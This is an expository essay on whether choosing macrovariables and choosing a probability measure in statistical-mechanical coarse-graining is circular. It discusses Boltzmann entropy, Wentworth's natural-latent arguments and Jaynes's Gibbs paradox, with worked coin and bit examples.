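# The circularity between choosing macrovariables and choosing a probability measure in coarse-graining

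## Macrostates, probability measures and how each can depend on the other

Coarse-graining replaces a complete description of a system with a less detailed one, in which many complete descriptions count as the same. Statistical mechanics, which explains the large-scale behaviour of matter in terms of its particles, relies on it throughout. For example, describing a gas by its pressure groups together all the arrangements of molecules that would produce that pressure.

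A coarse-grained description requires choosing coarse variables and a measure, which is a rule for how large or how likely each group of microstates is. People who argue that some coarse variables are natural usually derive them from a probability measure, but often they wrote down that measure after choosing the variables. The argument then seems circular, and it takes some care to tell when it really is and whether that matters.

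### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

A microstate, written x, is a complete specification of a system. For a gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. Physicists call the set of all possible microstates the phase space. A macrovariable, written M, is a function of the microstate that keeps only some of its information, such as the pressure or the number of molecules in the left half of the box. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share one value of M. Every microstate has exactly one value of M, so the macrostates cover the phase space without overlapping, which makes them a partition of it.

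Instruments have limited resolution, so in practice a macrostate covers a small range of values. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) builds the partition from a list of macrovariables, each rounded to a multiple of some step size. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate when all their rounded values agree. The physicist still has to choose the variables and decide how coarsely to round them.

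A measure μ gives each set of microstates a non-negative size, and the sizes of sets that do not overlap add up. If the whole space has size 1, μ is a probability measure. A measure suits coarse-grained descriptions because it applies to sets and not only to single outcomes, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) adopts it for that reason in a study of rows of magnetic spins. In mechanics the usual choice is the Liouville measure, which is ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta. A cloud of microstates evolving under Hamilton's equations, the standard form of the laws of motion for an isolated system, can change shape but not volume.

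Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy brings the partition and the measure together:

S = k log μ(macrostate)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and log is the natural logarithm. A system has the entropy of whichever macrostate its microstate lies in. In a large system, the macrostates differ enormously in size. According to Goldstein and colleagues, one macrostate, thermal equilibrium, usually takes up more than 99.99% of the volume available at a given energy. Boltzmann used this imbalance to explain why entropy tends to rise. A microstate that starts in a small macrostate will move into larger ones unless the motion is specially contrived.

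### Four coins

An example with four coins shows how much the result depends on the partition. The coins have 16 microstates, from HHHH to TTTT. Let the measure count microstates, so that each has size 1, and let M be the number of heads.

| Heads | Microstates | Entropy | Probability, fair coins | Probability, each coin 0.9 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39k | 0.25 | 0.0036 |
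| 2 | 6 | 1.79k | 0.375 | 0.0486 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.39k | 0.25 | 0.2916 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 |

The state HHHH is alone in its cell, so its entropy is k ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, and it is as far from equilibrium as four coins can get. If the microstates are instead grouped by the first coin only, there are two cells of 8 microstates each. All 16 microstates then have the same entropy, k ln 8, or about 2.08k, so HHHH is no further from equilibrium than any other state.

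The measure matters just as much. If we keep the grouping by number of heads but bias each coin to land heads with probability 0.9, the most probable cell moves from two heads to four. Four heads then has probability 0.6561, and two heads has 0.0486. Using these probabilities in Boltzmann's formula in place of the count would give HHHH the highest entropy, about 2.6k above the two-heads cell, which previously had the highest.

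Arguments about coarse variables also use Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. It is defined for a whole distribution, whereas Boltzmann's entropy is defined for a single cell. For four fair coins, the microstate has 4 bits of Shannon entropy and the number of heads has 2.03. The other 1.97 bits are the average uncertainty that remains once we know the number of heads, and they equal the average Boltzmann entropy of the cells, converted into bits.

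The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when A and B are independent. They are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning A doesn't change the probabilities for B. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one landing heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and somebody picks a kind at random and tosses four coins of that kind. Each coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads, but if the first does, the probability for the second rises to 0.82. The mutual information between the two tosses is about 0.32 bits. Given the kind, the tosses are independent. The number of heads contains all the information the four tosses give about the kind, so under this measure it is worth singling out as a summary. Under the measure for four fair coins, there is no hidden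 kind to learn about, so the same reasoning gives no grounds for singling out any summary.

### Two rules and the loop between them

The mint example follows a general rule, F, that takes a measure μ and returns macrovariables M = F(μ). Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply a rule of this type when they group all observed histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Another such rule is to search for natural latents. These are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another once their values are known, and that can be determined from any single part.

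Rule G takes macrovariables and returns a measure, μ = G(M). The reasoning is circular if F is supposed to justify the same macrovariables that G used to produce F's measure.

Boltzmann's definition does not create this loop by itself. The formula takes a partition and a measure as separate inputs, and volume in phase space requires no partition, just as one can count the microstates of four coins without grouping them. The usual presentations introduce the measure before the partition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) introduces a mechanical system as a state space, a law of evolution and a measure, and brings in macrostates afterwards. Chen's list of ingredients in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) has the volume measure fourth and the partition fifth. Even applying F to the Liouville measure would give only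 a one-way derivation from μ to M, since the circle also requires G.

G enters the measure by several routes, and the simplest is a constraint on averages. Suppose we know only that four coins show 3.6 heads on average. A common recommendation is to adopt the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one compatible with that average, which makes each coin land heads independently with probability 0.9. If we instead knew only that the first coin lands heads nine times in ten, the same method would make the other three coins fair. The probability of HHHH is 0.6561 in the first case and 0.1125 in the second, so the measure depends on which variable is averaged.

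The second route is conditioning on a starting macrostate. To explain why entropy was lower in the past, Chen assumes that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy (the Past Hypothesis) and that the initial microstate has a uniform probability distribution over that macrostate (the Statistical Postulate). A different partition would give a different starting region and so a different distribution. With four coins in the state HHHT, someone who learns only that there are three heads spreads the probability over four microstates, while someone who learns only that the first coin is heads spreads it over eight. The dependence is partial, however. "Uniform" means uniform by volume, so G in this form restricts a measure that was there before any partition.

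The third route is the choice of which variables count as observables. It is easier to overlook because nobody writes down a formula for G. Shalizi and Moore represent observation by a function from microstates to instrument readings, then apply their rule to the probabilities of those readings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) likewise begins with two agents who already agree on a distribution over some observables. An observer who sees only the first of the four coins has a distribution over two outcomes, and no version of F applied to that distribution can return the number of heads.

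One cannot tell from a measure alone whether a loop is present. The distribution with four independent coins at 0.9 heads can come from a constraint on the average number of heads, which is a case of G. It can also come from a machine that stamps lopsided coins, which would produce the same frequencies even if no one ever counted heads. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish between distributions over microstates that express an observer's ignorance, the statistics of a preparation procedure, or the set of microstates that look alike at the macroscopic level. A distribution over macroscopically similar microstates depends on macrovariables by construction. One that describes a preparation procedure need not. One that expresses ignorance may or may not, depending on what the observer is ignorant of.

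### Three complaints that need separate answers

Critics of coarse-graining often conflate the circularity objection with two others. The circularity objection is that the choice of macrovariables M depends on the probability measure μ, which is itself chosen on the basis of M.

A second complaint is underdetermination, meaning that nothing singles out one choice as correct. *Coarse grains*, a 2001 paper, states, "There is no law of Nature that defines the coarse grains." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Boltzmann's derivation of the equilibrium distribution, which lays a grid over the states of a single particle. The derivation works only if the grid runs parallel to the position and momentum axes and its cells do not shrink to zero. The encyclopedia finds none of the justifications offered for this grid entirely satisfactory. Underdetermination is a real difficulty,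 but it is not circular. Even with the counting measure on four coins permanently fixed, one can still have no reason to prefer the number of heads to the state of the first coin as the macrovariable.

The underdetermination is more serious when the choice of variable is left open than when only the cell boundaries are. *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) presents it as troubling that an arbitrary procedure should yield measurable thermodynamic quantities that do not depend on the arbitrary choice. Goldstein and colleagues reply to such worries that the arbitrariness shrinks as the number of particles grows. This is true of the boundary of the equilibrium cell. With 10²³ coins, the narrowest possible equilibrium cell, "exactly half heads", has an entropy only about 27k below that of the entire space, which is near 7 × 10²² k, so the exact boundary makes no practical difference.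 But adding coins does not remove the dependence on the choice of variable. The state with all coins heads up has entropy 0 when one groups by the number of heads and nearly the full 7 × 10²² k when one groups by the first coin.

The remaining complaint is that the choice of macrovariables is relative to an observer. In Shalizi and Moore's account, the process starts from variables that somebody can observe and cares about, so creatures with other senses might start from different ones. *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) describes the choice of macroscopic variables as "hand-drawing a borderline between microscopic and macroscopic", and gives a principle for drawing it, which is to include the independent extensive variables (those that scale with the size of the system) that have not reached equilibrium within the time one can probe, along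 with any slow local ones. The choice varies with the observer's time window, but for a given window the physics of the system largely determines it. So a choice can be relative to an observer without being arbitrary or circular. For example, an observer who can see only the first coin has a definite partition and needed no probabilities to arrive at it.

### Vicious circles and fixed points

Two definitions can depend on each other and still determine both terms. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with algebra. If x is defined as y − 1 and y as x/2, the only solution is x = −2 and y = −1. But if x is defined as y − 1 and y as x + 1, the two equations are equivalent, and x can be any number. A landlord who defines a big dog as one that isn't small, and a small dog as one that isn't big, likewise leaves both terms undetermined.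 The essay also cites a type of clustering algorithm that assigns data points to clusters using the clusters' parameters, and computes those parameters from the assigned points. Its solutions are rarely unique, but for almost all data sets they are isolated from one another.

This suggests calling the circle between macrovariables and measures vicious if it excludes no candidate macrovariable. That is, F(G(M)) = M for every M, so the measure that G assigns to a macrovariable always leads F back to the same macrovariable. A self-consistent pair, or fixed point, is a macrovariable M and a measure μ that satisfy both M = F(μ) and μ = G(M). In a vicious circle every macrovariable belongs to a fixed point, so finding one gives no reason to prefer its macrovariable to any other.

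The coins illustrate both cases. Let G be the recipe from above, which takes a variable and its average and returns the most spread-out distribution. Let F return the coarsest variable that determines a microstate's probability. If we start with the number of heads and an average of 3.6, G returns independent coins that each land heads with probability 0.9. The probability of a microstate then depends only on its number of heads, so F returns the number of heads. If we start with the first coin instead, F returns the first coin. The same happens with any other variable whose average differs from its value under fair coins. This circle is therefore vicious, and it can't be used to show that the number of heads is a natural variable.

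Suppose G stays the same but F is replaced by a rule that compares two candidates, the number of heads and the first coin, and returns the one with more Shannon entropy. This toy rule is not meant to make physical sense, but it does depend on the measure. If the coins always showed exactly two heads, it would pick the first coin. If we start with the number of heads, G returns a measure under which the number of heads has 1.16 bits and the first coin has 0.47, so the new rule returns the number of heads. If we start with the first coin, G returns a measure under which the number of heads has 1.90 bits and the first coin has 0.47, so the rule again returns the number of heads. The two choices depend on each other as much as before, but only the pair containing the number of heads satisfies both rules. Other rules may allow several pairs, which leaves some underdetermination even though the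 circularity is no longer a problem, or no pairs, as with the equations x = y + 1 and y = x + 1.

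## What natural-abstraction arguments assume before they find a summary variable

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the environment determines which summaries of a system are useful, regardless of who observes it. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, he divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of summaries on which many different kinds of minds would converge. The second is that humans mostly use those summaries. The third is that the summaries come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, because very little of what happens in one small region affects regions far away.

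If the hypothesis is true, people who describe a gas by its temperature have identified a feature of gases, and other observers would come to describe gases the same way. That would give the choice of macrovariables the independent support that it lacks according to the circularity objection. But Wentworth's arguments are instances of rule F, the step from a measure to macrovariables, so they take probabilities as input. Whether they provide independent support therefore depends on what someone has to settle before using them.

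### From a list of questions to information at a distance

An earlier essay in the same line of work, *Public Static*, defines abstraction as starting with a detailed low-level model and a set of queries about it, then keeping only the information relevant to the answers. For an ideal gas, the low-level model consists of the molecules, the forces between them and a distribution representing our knowledge of their initial state. The queries are combinations of macroscopic measurements, such as whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume 1 m³ and the temperature 110 K. The resulting summary consists of temperature, volume and number of particles, as expected, because the queries were already about macrovariables.

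The essay's author admits to a kind of cheating in two other examples, a street map and the announcement "I am going to play tennis". The queries in those examples are just whatever the summary answers, and by that standard anything could count as a summary of anything. The author proposes keeping whatever information is relevant to variables far away, instead of listing queries. Noise in the variables in between destroys most of the detail. For example, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass matter.

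*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) turned this idea into a theorem about successive Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know its values, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. Successive layers of air around a toaster are an example, labelled B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, working outwards. Each layer can pass on only the information about B₀ that it received from the one before, so the mutual information I(B₀;Bₙ) never rises as n grows. It can't fall below zero, so it levels off. In the limit, everything that Bₙ still reveals about B₀ lies in some function fₙ(Bₙ) whose value stays the same from one layer to the next with probability 1, and all other information about B₀ is lost.

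For example, suppose each layer holds two bits, and the bits in the first layer are fair coin tosses. Each later layer copies the first bit from the layer before it with a 10% chance of error, and copies the second perfectly. The first bit carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. The second still carries 1 bit after any number of steps, so f is the second bit. In an isolated box of gas, the layers can be successive moments in time, and the total energy corresponds to the second bit.

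The theorem may seem close to a tautology, since a quantity that can't rise and can't go below zero must converge. Its more useful result is that whatever survives takes the form of an equation between layers, which is often much easier to search for than a full probability distribution. But the theorem doesn't specify how quickly the rest fades, and a real chain has finitely many layers.

The theorem also needs a probability measure and a chain of layers. An observer who knew which steps had flipped the first bit could undo the flips and recover the bit at any distance, so the bit counts as lost only under a distribution that leaves the flips uncertain. The choice of layers matters too. Filan raised the case of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn along the two beams would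 give different abstractions. He added that he had versions of the result that do without layers and involve searching for any patch of the world that shares information with the house. The geometry matters less in those versions, but calculating the shared information still requires a distribution.

### Two agents who share a distribution

Wentworth and Lorell replace the infinite chain with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model that explains these parts using a latent variable, meaning a quantity that neither agent observes directly. The two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

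Two conditions settle the matter. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given the latent Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. Redundancy requires that each part alone determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

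The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to pass through the mediator, and a variable that can be computed from either one alone is shared information. For the exact case, suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for each value of Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

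The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. In one of the paper's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is heads or tails depending on which came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If she initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, she has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first median after seeing the second batch. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. These figures depend heavily on her prior. If she had been certain the coin was fair, she would have learned nothing about the first median from the second batch, and her uncertainty about it would have stayed close to one bit.

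Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's if hers is redundant, which gives her the translation guarantee. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. For the same reason, he may use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Any two natural latents over the same parts also determine each other, so they contain the same information.

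All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution P(X₁, X₂), although Wentworth and Lorell allow them to disagree about other observables. They also assume that the agents agree on how to divide the observables into X₁ and X₂. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics works for any division. Rule F therefore takes two inputs here, a measure and a division into parts. For any given pair, it returns at most one answer, up to relabelling. This is a strong result, but it does not cover agents who start from different measures or divisions.

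A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Three tosses of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, even approximately. A redundant variable would have to be readable from a single toss, and knowing one toss neither reveals the others nor makes them independent. But if the coin is tossed 1,000 times and the tosses are split into two parts of 500, the bias is an approximate natural latent, because either half gives a good estimate of it. The bias is the same in both cases, so the way the tosses are grouped affects whether a natural latent exists.

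### Four bits, divided two ways

A small example shows how both inputs affect the result. Let X₁ consist of the bits a₁ and b₁, and let X₂ consist of the bits a₂ and b₂. Each bit is a fair coin toss, but in some of the cases below, two of the bits always match.

| Distribution | Division into parts | Shared information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = a₂, otherwise independent | (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) | 1 bit | a |
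| b₁ = b₂, otherwise independent | (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) | 1 bit | b |
| a₁ = a₂, otherwise independent | (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) | 0 | a constant |
| All four independent | any | 0 | a constant |

In the first two rows, each part has the same distribution on its own, with the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally likely. The two joint distributions also have the same Shannon entropy, 3 bits, because each spreads its probability evenly over 8 of the 16 microstates. However much data you had on one part alone, you could not tell whether to summarise it by a or by b, because that depends on its correlation with the other part, which only the joint distribution contains.

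The third row has the same distribution as the first but groups the bits differently. Since the pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are independent, any variable that could be read off from either pair alone would be independent of itself and therefore constant. The one interesting regularity in the system is now inside a single part, so the method misses it.

The last row is the counting measure on all 16 microstates. It requires no macrovariables, but F finds nothing in it. The correlation in the first row could come from a cable that copies a₁ into a₂, in which case it is a fact about the system and a natural latent captures it. But someone could also produce the same distribution by conditioning the counting measure on a₁ = a₂. That would be a case of rule G, and finding a would then be no evidence that a is natural.

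### The source of the equilibrium distribution

In their temperature example, Wentworth and Lorell assume that an ideal gas is in equilibrium in a fixed container and that we don't yet know its temperature. Measuring any one chunk, small compared with the container but containing many molecules, gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which provides redundancy. They expect chaos to make the detailed states of well-separated chunks approximately independent given the temperature, which provides mediation. So temperature should be an approximate natural latent. They offer this argument as intuition, without a formal derivation.

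In textbook statistical mechanics, a chunk at temperature T has a probability density proportional to e^(−E(x)/kT), where E(x) is the energy of its microstate. The joint density of two chunks at the same temperature is the product of their individual densities. This makes the chunks independent given T, so mediation is built into the formula. Redundancy requires many molecules in each chunk. The energy of n molecules of a simple gas gives an estimate of T with a relative error of about √(2/(3n)), which is 0.08% for a million molecules. With three molecules, the error would be nearly 50%, and temperature would no longer be redundant.

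The microstate enters this formula only through its energy, which is why temperature is the summary. Whether the argument is circular therefore depends on how one derives the formula. One derivation takes the maximum-entropy distribution for a given average energy, which is rule G again, with energy as the variable chosen in advance. Another starts from the dynamics, which conserve total energy and scramble almost everything else. This second derivation has its own difficulties, but it doesn't begin by choosing energy as a macrovariable. Wentworth and Lorell's appeal to chaos suggests the second derivation. In the interview, however, Wentworth also recommended maximum-entropy distributions for describing abstractions in general, because a generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem connects them with the existence of compact summaries.

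A measure also has to rule out unusual gases. Suppose every molecule in the left half of a box had a mirror image in the right half, with a mirrored velocity. Each half on its own could look like an ordinary gas in equilibrium, as each pair of bits did in the table. But either half would determine the other completely, so the natural latent between them would be the entire arrangement of one half, about 10²³ numbers. Nobody expects to come across such a gas, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't exclude it. Excluding it takes either a fact about how gases are prepared or a measure under which mirrored arrangements are extremely improbable.

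### Probability from limited precision and chaos

Filan asked Wentworth where the probabilities come from if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth answered that they come from limited measurement precision combined with chaos. He gave the example of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, so an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after about thirty collisions. An observer with a ruler can't detect a nanometre's difference in a ball's position, but that difference soon has a large effect on how the balls move.

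Filan objected that observers are physical systems too. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world as a whole evolves deterministically and two different states never evolve into the same state. And if the balls' later positions depend so sensitively on their earlier ones, the later positions are in effect a very precise measurement of the balls' initial state. He asked why the observer doesn't measure that state equally well.

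Wentworth replied that information is lost in the function from the table's state to the observer's readings, so the physics can preserve every difference even when the readings do not. He also denied that sensitivity gives everything a record of everything else. Suppose a system's state is a long string of bits, and we can see only the first ten. At each step, the visible bits come to depend on one more bit of the initial state. After many steps they may depend on a hundred initial bits, but ten bits can't contain the values of a hundred. Finally, he argued that a person has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so the person's state can't encode the state of everything else unless everything else has some extremely simple structure.

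Filan then asked whether thermodynamics implies such a structure, since the universe supposedly began in a state of low entropy, which might be easy to encode. Wentworth answered, "Not that I know of." A better reply is that even the tiny starting macrostate of the Past Hypothesis can contain an enormous number of microstates, so a brief description of it can leave nearly all the details open. But this reply explains our uncertainty using a macrostate and a uniform distribution over it, when the aim was to derive macrovariables from probabilities.

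The account based on precision and chaos also has a gap, because a ruler reading limits which microstates are possible but doesn't determine how probable each one is. In a simplified version of Wentworth's string of bits, the state is an endless string of binary digits, each step deletes the leading digit, and an observer can read the first ten. After ten steps, the observer sees only digits that were hidden at the start. This explains why prediction fails, but it doesn't imply that the 1,024 possible readings are equally likely. They are if the hidden digits behave like fair coin tosses, but if the hidden digits are mostly ones, the readings will be mostly ones too.

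Chaos makes the choice of measure matter less, because many different smooth distributions over the initial state can lead to nearly the same probabilities later. But "smooth" here means smooth with respect to ordinary length or volume, which is already a measure. So before the summary variable F can be defined, Wentworth's account requires an instrument, whose readings partition the microstates, and at least a rough measure over the states that the instrument can't tell apart.

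### What depends on the observer's sensors

In a 2024 conversation with Wentworth about the role of the instrument, Martín Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction for us because we care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, temperature and volume together summarise nearly everything that observations of a gas reveal about its state much later, which includes the particle's position. He made an exception for something like the tenth binary digit of the position, which nobody can predict better than chance, so the best summary for predicting it is empty.

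Soto replied that grouping microstates by pressure and grouping them by the particle's location cut across each other, so we learn nothing about the particle's location from the pressure. Both are partly right. Pressure, temperature and volume are sufficient for predicting the particle's later position, because no other available information would help, but they are more than the prediction requires. Once the gas has had time to mix, the particle could be anywhere in the container, so knowing the container is enough. If a natural summary has to be the smallest one that serves the purpose, which summary is natural depends on that purpose.

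Wentworth next argued that people don't choose which macrostates to track, because their observations determine which states they can tell apart. They can only choose to discard some of what they observe. He said that because our instruments have finite precision, our observations pick out pressure, temperature and volume. Soto inferred that an observer with different sensors could tell different states apart and might therefore arrive at different natural abstractions, and Wentworth accepted this.

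That considerable concession makes the summary relative to the observer, but it doesn't make the argument circular. If biology or engineering determines an observer's sensors, the derivation goes in one direction, from the sensors to a distribution over readings, then to a summary.

Soto worried that if an AI system developed goals about molecular-scale patterns, its abstractions might diverge from ours. Wentworth replied that some goals favor general intelligence. He compared them to a game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps players to track many summaries and be able to learn new ones as needed. Soto restated the idea in terms of sensors. Humans can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. Agents that keep extending their senses this way should come to track similar sets of macrostates, whatever they started with, and Wentworth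 agreed.

This reply turns a claim about theorems into a prediction about how agents develop, and it brings back the possibility of a loop. People built thermal cameras because they already had a theory in which temperature mattered. Agents use their current summaries to choose new instruments, the instruments supply a new distribution over readings, and F applied to that distribution gives new summaries. Agents who start with different sensors will converge only if this process leads them to the same summaries.

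The four bits show how convergence could fail. Suppose a₁ and a₂ always match, and an observer can see only b₁ and b₂. These are independent, so the observer finds no natural latent and has no evidence that another pair of bits is worth looking for. An observer who happens to try many kinds of new sensors will eventually discover a, but one who uses only existing summaries to decide which sensors to build may never do so. Soto thought convergence was likely in practice but considered its extent an open question. He also doubted that one could avoid the question by calling a partition natural if it helps predict many others, because relabelling the states can always produce just as many partitions that some rival partition would help predict.

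Another objection is that the ideal gas example may not generalize. An ideal gas has essentially one set of useful summaries, and agents with almost any purpose would arrive at it. A more complicated environment may contain a vast number of natural abstractions at different scales. Agents with limited resources would learn only the few that help them, so two agents could use mostly different abstractions even if both were capable of learning all of them.

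A critique published in 2026 denies that even the gas is a clear success for the hypothesis. It accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes that they generally exist in the world regardless of the observer. Wentworth had written in 2025 that a gas's energy, particle count and volume summarise everything that an observer with any kind of mind could use to predict its motion after a fairly short time. The critique responds that Boltzmann's entropy requires physicists to divide phase space into cells whose size they choose. The fine-grained entropy of a distribution over microstates stays constant, and only a coarse-grained version increases. The critique concludes that the variables of thermodynamics depend on choices that the microscopic physics does not determine.

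The point about cells is weaker than it looks, because the conditions for a natural latent do not mention cells in phase space. Rescaling the cells changes the entropy of a gas by an amount proportional to the number of particles, so entropy differences between macrostates with the same number of particles stay the same. A related objection in the critique is that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature. But redundancy requires only that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), where f₁ and f₂ can be different functions. For example, one can estimate a shared temperature from molecular speeds in one part and from the spectrum of the radiation in another.

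The critique is stronger on the measure. It notes that an ordinary gas's one-way approach to equilibrium depends on the Past Hypothesis, an assumption about the beginning of the universe. The distribution that makes distant chunks independent given their temperature depends on that assumption too. Wentworth has compared information at a distance to the conservation of energy, which holds whether or not anyone records it. But energy is conserved along every trajectory of an isolated gas, including one that starts from the mirrored arrangement. The claim that all other information is lost concerns a probability distribution over trajectories, and it would be false for the mirrored gas.

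## The dispute over whether the choice of macrostates is subjective

The charge that entropy depends on a human choice is much older than the work on natural abstractions. Philosophers of physics usually discuss it using the word "subjective", which is ambiguous. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, borrows a distinction between a weaker kind of objectivity, which requires only that observers agree, and a stronger kind, which requires independence from human cognition. Physicists mostly agree about the entropy of a litre of steam, so the dispute is about the stronger kind.

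Anyone who defends a partition has to start from something, such as an instrument, a probability distribution, the dynamics, or a question somebody wants answered. That starting point determines whether the defence is circular.

### Limited precision and separate scales

The most common justification of coarse-graining is that every measurement of position or momentum has some error, so physicists make the cells of the partition about as large as that error. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, objects that this makes the physics depend on the observer. A gas spreads through its container no matter what anyone knows about it, so an explanation of the spreading shouldn't depend on the precision of our instruments.

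Frigg describes two replies to the charge of subjectivity. Both defend J. Willard Gibbs's version of coarse-graining, which averages a probability distribution within each cell. The first is that thermodynamics has no concept of a microstate, so grouping microstates can't contradict it as long as the macroscopic quantities come out right. The second is that once the cells are given, the dynamics alone determine whether a distribution spreads evenly over them, whether or not anyone is observing. Critics answer that the cells still came from the limits of observation. For Frigg, the disagreement depends on whether equilibrium would mean anything to a creature with unlimited powers of observation, which might see a gas as a complicated pattern that never settles.

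Robertson argues that measurement precision is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a coarse-graining. Cells that match what we can observe may follow no law of their own, in which case the present cell isn't enough to predict the next. Physicists also derive irreversible equations without consulting the resolution of any microscope, and better microscopes are unlikely to change the derivations.

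A second justification is that the microscopic and macroscopic scales are objectively separate, just as dark and bright are different even though nobody can say exactly where one ends. Frigg replies that classical mechanics contains no such separation. It has no equivalent of Planck's constant, which in quantum mechanics limits how narrowly a state can be confined in both position and momentum.

Either justification, even if accepted, establishes only that cells should have some finite size and leaves open which quantities to divide into cells. Boltzmann ran into this problem in 1877, when he divided the possible states of a single molecule into cells and looked for the allocation of molecules to cells that can come about in the most ways. He got the correct equilibrium distribution when he used equal cells of position and momentum, but the wrong one when he used equal steps of energy.

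Boltzmann's argument treats all cells alike, so the number of molecules in a cell of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). But in three dimensions, the volume of momentum space between E and E + ΔE grows as √E. Cells of equal width in energy therefore give too little weight to high energies, and the average energy of a molecule comes out as kT instead of 3kT/2. By counting the cells equally, Boltzmann in effect treated them as equal in size, so he chose a measure when he chose the cells.

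The choice of partition can become circular. Frigg asks what distinguishes good partitions from bad ones, other than their ability to reproduce the correct distribution. If nothing does, physicists are choosing the cells to suit the distribution, so the cells can't explain it unless there is a separate reason to count equal volumes equally, which defenders of the Liouville measure claim to have. The distribution itself is still well supported, because experiments confirm it and, as Frigg notes, James Clerk Maxwell derived it in 1860 from symmetry considerations that involve no partition.

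Physicists also cannot introduce the cells for convenience and then remove them by shrinking them to zero, because the entropy in Boltzmann's derivation diverges in that limit. According to Frigg, difficulties like these led Roger Penrose to conclude that entropy in present-day theory is a "convenience" and not fundamental.

The appeal to precision is not circular in itself, because the partition comes first and choosing it on the basis of instruments requires no probability measure. But a partition chosen this way may be useless.

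### Two experimenters and one container of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes accepted that entropy depends on human choices and denied that this was a defect. In a 1965 paper he endorsed Eugene Wigner's remark that entropy is an anthropomorphic concept. He held that entropy is a property of a description of a system, and that the same system has a different entropy for each set of macrovariables an experimenter might control or measure.

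In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart. A container has one mole of the first kind on the left of a barrier and one mole of the second on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. An experimenter who knows of only one kind removes the barrier and observes no change. For her, the entropy stays the same and putting the barrier back restores the original state.

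Later, somebody discovers a substance that dissolves one kind of argon but not the other. An experimenter who has it can make membranes that let only one kind through and use them as pistons. Each gas then pushes against its own membrane as it expands from half the container into the whole. At 300 K, the two gases together do 2RT ln 2 of work, or about 3.5 kJ, where R is the gas constant. For him, simply removing the barrier wastes that work and raises the entropy by 2R ln 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin.

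If the first experimenter watched him, she would see heat from the surroundings turned into work while the argon, by her measurements, ended up as it began. That would seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes argues that the second law holds for a given set of macrovariables only as long as nobody manipulates a variable outside the set.

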